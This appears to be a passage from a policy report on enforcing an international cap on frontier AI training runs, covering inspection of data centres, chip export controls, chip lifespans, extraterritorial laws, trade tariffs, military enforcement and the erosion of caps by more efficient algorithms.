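Harack, Trager and colleagues make the same distinction in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They argue that governments can learn about each other's chips and power supplies without permission, but need the inspected state's cooperation to learn reliably what the chips are computing. They also make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that training across many sites will work with little loss, which means an agreement would have to cover small data centres as well.

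Inspectors with a right of entry can check the operator's record of chip-hours by re-running a sample of the declared work on machines both sides trust. They then assess whether the remaining unexplained chip-hours are enough for a forbidden training run.

Over 90 days, 100,000 H100s provide 216 million chip-hours. At 40% of the chips' top speed, a training run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 69 million, so the operator must convincingly account for at least 68% of the chip-hours to rule out such a run. A run of 10^24 FLOP needs only about 690,000 chip-hours. Under a cap that low, the operator would have to account for 99.7%, and a few days of poor records could hide a violation.

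Less intrusive measurements are easier for a host to accept but reveal less. Inspectors could attach tamper-resistant meters that record power use and traffic between chips, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board points out that these can't show what the chips are computing. Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to identify training from power use alone if the operator was trying to deceive inspectors. They are more hopeful about limiting the data that can leave a group of chips, so that it can send text to customers but can't efficiently exchange training updates with other sites. This limit would have to become stricter as distributed training needs less bandwidth.

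Harack and colleagues judge that even cooperating governments could not verify rules about data-centre computations today, but probably could after about five years of serious effort. Their plan needs special hardware in each data centre and a jointly trusted facility to process the results. Experts disagree widely on whether verification built into hardware could work between rival states. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports estimates ranging from feasible in two years for tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

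| Kind of dispersal | Can the parties find the sites? | With a right of entry | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One campus split into large sites | Usually, from power supplies and construction | Inspectors can count chips and check workloads, with more places to visit | They can estimate capacity but not what the chips are doing |
| Many small sites | Often not, especially if a run needs only a few | They must find each site first, then connect it to the others | They depend on informants, purchase records and intelligence |
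| Sites in several states | As easily as sites of the same size in one state | They must combine records from every host | One missing record can leave the total unknown |

An inspector can treat an undeclared cluster in a party's own territory as a violation and demand an explanation for a declared one, but a third country that has signed nothing can build openly and refuse to explain. Host countries also have reasons unrelated to a cap to restrict access. According to Khaleej Times' *UAE's AI build-out depends on a united approach* (2026), the UAE government's head of cyber security said in November 2026 that data centres had to be "secured as sovereign assets" and that the protection should extend to every supplier with remote access. He was talking about defending against attackers, but a government with that policy would be unlikely to let foreign inspectors examine its customers' workloads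 without an agreement.

Even a host that follows the rules can't prove that its chips aren't training a forbidden model just by showing where they are. If it keeps its records secret, the parties have to decide how suspicious to be of an ordinary, fully visible data centre.

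## Could the parties close the route without every state joining?

The parties could probably keep third countries from hosting the largest training runs for several years, even if some states never joined. This would require the United States and China to enforce the agreement against their own companies and not sell chips to states outside it. Small runs would be much harder to stop, because many places already have enough chips for them. Better algorithms would also weaken a fixed cap every year unless governments limited research too.

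MIRI argues for a coalition without every state, made up of the United States, China, and countries such as Taiwan and the Netherlands that control important steps in chipmaking. Members would refuse chips to outsiders, forbid their own citizens and companies to help with banned work abroad, monitor any chips that outsiders rented inside the coalition, and disrupt a dangerous project as a last resort. MIRI says that partial adoption "is not a deal-breaker", but it considers it vital that countries with very large numbers of advanced chips join, through inducements or under pressure. Most countries could therefore stay out, as long as the largest hubs joined.

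The measures work unevenly against the three routes out of a cap:

| Measure | A developer that moves abroad | A party's secret programme | The host's own programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing chips and parts | Limits new sites, not rented chips | Weak if the party supplies the chips | Limits growth |
| Laws on people and companies | Strong | Weak, since the culprit enforces the law | Removes some foreign staff |
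| Persuading the hub to join | Strong | Strong if inspectors can enter | Strong |
| Trade penalties | Strong if the developer needs customers | Weak | Depends on the host's other exports |
| Force | Possible, but rarely necessary | Risks conflict between the parties | Possible, with a high risk of error |

### Refusing chips and spare parts

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, parties could sell AI chips to one another with tracking and a presumption of approval, while sales to anyone outside would face a presumption of denial. The rules for chipmaking machines would be stricter, with even a sale between parties needing the consent of both the United States and China, because a state could join, build a chip industry and then leave.

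Restricting the supply of AI chips would require only a few companies to cooperate. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the finest features on chips, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron dominate the market for the memory that AI chips use. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares this with nuclear technology. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting countries coordinate their controls, covers dual-use goods that each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. *Superintelligence Strategy* uses the same group as a model for controlling AI chips. Suppliers can refuse to sell whether or not the buyer agrees, so restricting supply doesn't depend on the hubs joining.

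Cutting off chip supplies would mainly stop hubs from growing. If the parties did so after the first phase of Stargate UAE, the site would have about an eighth of its planned capacity, and a very large run there would take about eight times as long as it would at full capacity. A developer that rented chips already in place would be unaffected. A party government could also supply a secret programme from its own stock, if it could hide the transfer from the other party.

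Export controls are also hard to enforce after a sale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that they rely on governments being able to check who uses a chip, notice when it passes through another country and stop restricted customers from renting it, but the controls provide none of these abilities. The draft tries to prevent one form of diversion by treating broken chips as working until inspectors certify their destruction. It also bans unauthorised salvage, which would otherwise supply spare parts.

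### How long installed chips would last

MIRI expects the stock of useful chips outside the coalition to shrink as they break down and become obsolete. Chips currently become obsolete fairly quickly. Epoch AI looked at the five chip designs since Nvidia's V100 that have dropped out of frontier training and found a median of 3.9 years from a chip's release to the last frontier model trained on it, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that an owner with limited power may replace a working chip because a newer one earns more from the same electricity. But a cap would hold back the largest legal runs, and an evader that cannot buy newer chips has no reason to discard old ones that still work, so its supply would depend on how long they physically last.

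A much-repeated estimate is that AI chips last three years at most. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* attributes it to an unnamed Google architect. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* traces the remark to an anonymous investor's social media post, which appears to quote an interview from a service that pays experts by the hour. Goedecke also notes that Google says it has eight-year-old AI chips in full use. He adds that the head of Amazon Web Services said in February 2026 that the company had never retired a server of Nvidia A100s, a chip first made in 2020.

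The best long-term records of GPU failures come from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran 18,688 GPUs between 2012 and 2019, but researchers have interpreted them very differently. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses an average of 2.8 years before failure and assumes that about 30% of computing capacity wears out each year. The data in *SSH-Net* (2026) suggest a much lower rate. Of its 19,319 units, after data cleaning, 4,220 (about 22%) had a recorded first failure of one of the two main kinds. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* covers more than 100,000 GPU-years, and 4,220 failures over that time would be about 4% a year. The 2.8-year average may describe only the units that failed, in which case 30% is far too high.

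Titan's GPUs also received repairs that a hub's might not get, two to their mechanical assembly and one to their circuit boards. Their reliability depended on cooling as well.

Newer clusters have intermediate failure rates. While training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, Meta had 220 interruptions from GPU or memory faults in 54 days. Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* puts the annual failure rate at about 9%, though some of those chips may have worked again after a reset. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) describes a cluster of 128 second-hand V100s that had 58 incidents in a year, 50 of which needed no new hardware. The other eight affected five CPUs, two network cards and one GPU. A hub could probably find substitutes for most of those parts without Nvidia's help.

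*ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM had a worse experience, with hardware failures of 2–5% a month in its AI clusters. Many needed repair by the manufacturer. If nobody could make those repairs, even a 2% monthly failure rate would remove about 22% of the machines in a year.

The table applies these rates to the Malaysian campus at Nusajaya, which could now complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in about 50 days. It assumes that the surviving chips work together as efficiently as they do now.

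| Rate of loss | Chips left after 5 years | Time for 10^27 FLOP | Chips left after 10 years | Time for 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% a year, from Titan's recorded failures | 82% | 61 days | 66% | 75 days |
| 9% a year, from Meta's interruptions | 62% | 79 days | 39% | 127 days |
| 2% a month, IBM's lower rate without repairs | 30% | 166 days | 9% | 560 days |
| 30% a year, as in *GATE* | 17% | 295 days | 3% | 4.8 years |

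An operator would also need to keep some chips in reserve. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui 2025) estimates that a large system needs 5–20% extra capacity to cope with GPU failures. Even so, the lower failure rates look more plausible for the chips themselves, so refusing replacements would probably take a decade or more to disable a large hub. A shortage of network equipment or cooling parts could stop it sooner.

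### What Chinese chip exports would change

If China stayed outside the agreement, hubs could buy AI chips from Huawei. Scher and Thiergart warn that wider American export controls might speed up China's chip production. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and would probably sell most of them in China. Huawei's output has probably grown since.

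Suppose China sold a hub 20,000 chips a year, each 80% as fast as an H100. With the first year's delivery, the hub could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in less than two days and one of 10^26 in about six months, but 10^27 would take five years. Exports on that scale would therefore let the hub exceed a low cap immediately, but a high cap only after several deliveries. They could also maintain existing hubs. If 9% of chips failed each year, the same 20,000 chips would replace all the failures in a cluster of about 178,000 H100-equivalents.

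If China stayed outside the agreement, it would be free to train large models at home, which would worry the United States more than anything Malaysia did. If China joined, refusing to sell chips to hubs would be much more effective, but either government might still be tempted to sell a few to keep a hub on its side.

### Laws that follow people and companies

MIRI's draft would forbid parties to fund, host, supervise, teach or supply banned research, and would apply these prohibitions to a party's citizens and companies wherever they go. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country that hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third. Each of the three countries that was a party would have to stop its part of the arrangement.

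The wording leaves a gap, though. The duty not to assist covers banned research, such as work on more efficient training methods, while the ban on large training runs applies only within each party's jurisdiction. An American company that used familiar methods for a very large run in Malaysia could argue that it had done no banned research. To close this route, the parties would have to explicitly bar anyone under their authority from assisting training above the cap, wherever it takes place.

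American law already has rules of this kind. Since October 2022, American citizens, permanent residents and companies have needed a licence to support the production of advanced chips at certain Chinese factories, even when no American product is involved. Several equipment makers withdrew American staff from Chinese plants within days. Under another rule, sharing controlled technology with a foreign national can count as an export even if both people are in the United States.

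The rules on cloud customers are weaker. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to check the identity of foreign customers and report any large training runs those customers carry out, but the rule had not taken effect when President Biden left office a year later.

A ban on assistance would bind an American operator in Abu Dhabi much better than a state-owned one. If Microsoft ran a forbidden job there, the United States could fine the parent company, prosecute its executives and withdraw its licences. A local subsidiary would not be a way out if Congress copied American sanctions on Iran, which since 2012 have also covered foreign companies that Americans own or control. An Emirati state company answers to its own government, which could order it to continue. Its American engineers would have to leave, and the run might suffer, but the chips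 would stay. Washington could threaten the company's chip supply or its access to dollar payments, but that would be a dispute with a foreign government, which might decide that the run was worth the cost. (The July export rule pulls both ways, since it pushes G42 towards becoming an American company but exempts Emirati government agencies indefinitely.)

China would need similar laws for ByteDance and Alibaba, which already train models in Southeast Asia.

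These laws could matter a great deal because so few people know how to run a frontier project. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading developers have about 5,000 technical staff, and they cite the head of an Amazon research lab, who would trust fewer than 150 people with a very large amount of compute. MIRI proposes paying former AI developers to do safer research and warning them that they could face arrest if they moved abroad to do forbidden work. But a hub might need to attract only a few dozen of these people. Engineers from countries outside the agreement would also be free to work there, and the UAE already has the team behind its Falcon models.

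### What a hub would get for joining

A hub that joined could keep its data centres, serve its customers and go on buying chips, as long as inspectors could monitor their use. Private owners would keep their property. MIRI also wants members to have access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially useful work. Poorer states would get technical help, and the large economies would pay for much of the early monitoring. Under the draft, only members of its governing council contribute to the regular budget, and the only members at first would be the United States and China.

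Membership would address all three routes because the host would have to let inspectors in. It would also offer hubs more than the guaranteed nuclear fuel that governments offered Iran, because a hub would keep its computing industry and give up only the most dangerous use.

Belfield proposes a more direct exchange: a state could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its rules for large training runs. A hub would have a continuing reason to comply, because it would need the certificate for each new generation of chips. However, the scheme is for supervising frontier training, and a hub might value the chips less if a cap kept it from using them for the largest runs.

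Joining would also be hard to reverse. Under the draft agreement, a state that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents. A hub would be risking billions of dollars of equipment on an agreement run by two foreign governments, each with a veto. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, instead has a council of 15 members, ten of them elected, that takes most decisions by majority. Malaysia would probably prefer that arrangement, but Washington and Beijing might not, since either could be outvoted.

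Hubs could also gain bargaining power by waiting, as the last remaining tax haven would. The draft would give non-parties less reason to sign by letting them rent monitored chips inside the coalition. The parties could withdraw that access, as Scher and colleagues suggest they might, but a hub with plenty of its own chips would lose little.

### Penalties on trade

MIRI proposes banning imports of AI services from countries outside the agreement. Like a ban on selling forbidden models, this would put pressure on companies that need customers but very little on governments that don't.

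The closest precedent is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-damaging chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. About two dozen states signed it at first. Parties stopped importing CFCs from non-parties in 1990 and stopped exporting to them in 1993, and they later banned imports of products that contained CFCs. A country that stayed out would therefore lose suppliers and customers. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined.

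The economist Scott Barrett, in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), gives trade restrictions much of the credit for wide participation in the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals. But rich countries also agreed in 1990 to pay developing countries' costs of switching, and China and India joined after that. Chemical companies were also developing substitutes, whereas nobody can offer a compute hub a harmless replacement for a more capable model.

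The protocol also shows how an import ban on AI could fail. Its parties considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with them, and concluded in 1993 that this wasn't feasible. Many products of a forbidden model would pose the same problem. Customs officials could block a chatbot if they knew how its developer had trained it, but they couldn't tell that a model abroad had designed a drug or written the software in a car. If the developer published the weights, anyone could download them.

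Universal membership in the Montreal Protocol did not end cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had risen again, and later measurements traced much of the increase to eastern China. Scientists detected these emissions by sampling the air, but there is no similar test for a training run.

William Nordhaus's *Climate Clubs* (2015) gives some idea of how large a penalty on non-members would need to be. In his model, members of a club adopt a minimum carbon price and charge a tariff on all imports from countries that refuse. Without the tariff, countries leave the club because each does better by letting others cut emissions. With a carbon price of $25 a ton, a tariff of a few per cent brings in nearly every region. Higher carbon prices need larger tariffs, and a very high carbon price is hard to sustain even with a tariff of 10%.

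A government thinking only of money would join a cap if staying out cost it more than forbidden training earned:

smallest effective tariff = yearly income given up ÷ yearly exports to the parties

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a hub sells the parties $80 billion of goods a year, and that developers would pay $5 billion a year more for forbidden training than ordinary customers would pay for the same chips. If private companies own the data centres and the government collects a fifth of the extra money in tax, the government gives up $1 billion a year by joining, and a tariff above 1.25% on the hub's goods would outweigh that loss. If the government owns the data centres and keeps all $5 billion, the tariff has to exceed 6.25%. Both figures assume that the hub's exporters bear the whole tariff.

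A ban on AI services alone would be a much smaller penalty, because hubs sell few AI services of their own. A general tariff would work better on Malaysia, which exports many manufactured goods, than on Gulf states, which would sell their oil to other buyers. A tariff of this size would not persuade a government that valued the option of training a model for its own security. The parties would also hurt their own importers and might break trade agreements. Nordhaus recognised that his club would need changes to international trade law.

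### Sanctions, sabotage and force

If the other measures failed, the draft would let a party start with trade restrictions, asset freezes and visa bans and escalate to cyberattacks, seizure of chips and finally military strikes. Force would be a last resort, and the party would have to limit harm to civilians, publish its reasons and stop once the danger had passed. It could not use the threat as an excuse to seize territory or change a government. Scher and colleagues think stating these powers openly would deter evasion and make the powers harder to abuse.

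The threshold for acting is very low, however. A party needs credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence, but the draft presumes this aim whenever unauthorised development exceeds its training limits. If the UAE did not join and trained another model the size of Falcon 180B, the presumption could apply, although almost nobody would call such a model superintelligent. Any action under the draft must be necessary and proportionate, which ought to rule out a strike, but each party would judge this for itself, and the council would review its decision only afterwards.

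A hub could also object that it had never accepted these rules, since a treaty cannot bind a state that has not agreed to it. The draft invokes the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and many lawyers would deny that training a model is one. Parties would promise not to retaliate against one another for using force under the agreement, but a hub attacked under it would have made no such promise.

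The parties would have little time to correct a mistake. A very large run might take only a few weeks, and one of 10^24 FLOP could finish before the parties met. Sanctions often take years to change a government's policy, if they change it at all, so once a run had started the parties might have to choose between sabotage and letting it finish. If they misjudged what the chips were doing, a strike could destroy a data centre that was serving banks and hospitals.

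How much of this risk a government would accept depends on how dangerous it thinks a forbidden run would be. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares creating a single superintelligence outside the treaty to a mass thermonuclear exchange. A government that agreed might accept a serious chance of attacking the wrong building, while one that expected the run to produce a somewhat better commercial model would regard the same attack as an act of war.

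Scher and colleagues also mention less violent ways to stop a cluster, such as building chips that need regular approval from several countries to keep working. The parties could then disable a hub by withholding approval. This wouldn't work on existing chips, which lack such a lock, and a hub would be reluctant to buy new chips that Washington or Beijing could switch off.

### When a party protects its own programme

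Most of these measures assume that the parties want to stop the training run. MIRI acknowledges that parties might use states outside the agreement to hide their own research. A government would have no reason to prosecute a company working on its secret programme, or to deny chips to the country hosting that programme.

The draft's voting rules would make such a programme hard to challenge. A short-notice inspection needs the consent of both the United States and China, so either could block an inspection that threatened to expose its own programme. The other party could still rely on its intelligence services and act alone. But if China attacked an American project in a Gulf state with American bases, it would risk a war far more dangerous than most breaches of the cap. The more likely response would be to leave the agreement and resume training. That threat should deter cheating as long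 as both governments value the agreement and expect to catch each other.

Scher and colleagues raise the possibility of using third countries to help enforce the agreement. Parties could move important AI infrastructure there, so that others could confiscate or destroy it if one of them withdrew. A hub might then make the agreement more secure if both sides trusted it and could inspect it, but it would make the agreement less secure if it was close to only one of them.

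### How better algorithms erode a fixed cap

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third every year. Suppose a dangerous model would take 10^27 FLOP today and the cap is 10^26. After one year of such progress the model would need about 3.3 × 10^26, after two years 1.1 × 10^26, and a few weeks later a developer could train it legally. In general:

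years until the cap fails = log(compute needed today ÷ cap) ÷ log(yearly gain)

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Cap of 10^26 FLOP | Cap of 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times, the historical estimate | 2.1 years | 6.3 years |
| 1.5 times | 5.7 years | 17 years |
| 1.2 times | 12.6 years | 38 years |

The lower rows show what a limit on research might achieve. If the limit slowed progress from a factor of 3 a year to a factor of 1.2, either cap would last six times as long.

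Efficiency gains can also more than offset an evader's chip losses. If a hub loses 9% of its chips each year while algorithms become three times as efficient, it can do 0.91 × 3 = 2.7 times as much useful training as the year before, without any new chips. Refusing replacements would reduce the hub's effective capacity only if the yearly efficiency gain stayed below about 10%, or below 43% at a pessimistic loss rate of 30% a year. Denying chips and limiting research therefore depend on each other.

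Nobody knows how far a research limit would slow progress. Scher and colleagues describe such limits as normally a bad idea and propose one only because they see no alternative. A few people with ordinary computers might make an important discovery, and their work would be hard to detect. Progress can also come suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about seven.

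States outside the agreement could continue the research openly. MIRI expects that a rogue state with little compute would need many years to cancel out the coalition's advantage in chips, but a hub with half a million chips wouldn't be short of compute. It could test new methods in thousands of small runs and use existing models to help look for better methods, without training a model above the cap.

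The parties could lower the cap as training becomes more efficient. The draft lets the head of its technical body do so immediately for 30 days, after which the United States and China would have to agree to the change. But if efficiency triples each year, a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to about 4 × 10^22 within three years to stop the same models. The limit on unmonitored clusters, now 16 H100-equivalents, would fall below a single H100. Eventually, the parties would have to monitor ordinary people's computers, which Scher and colleagues consider undesirable even if it were possible.
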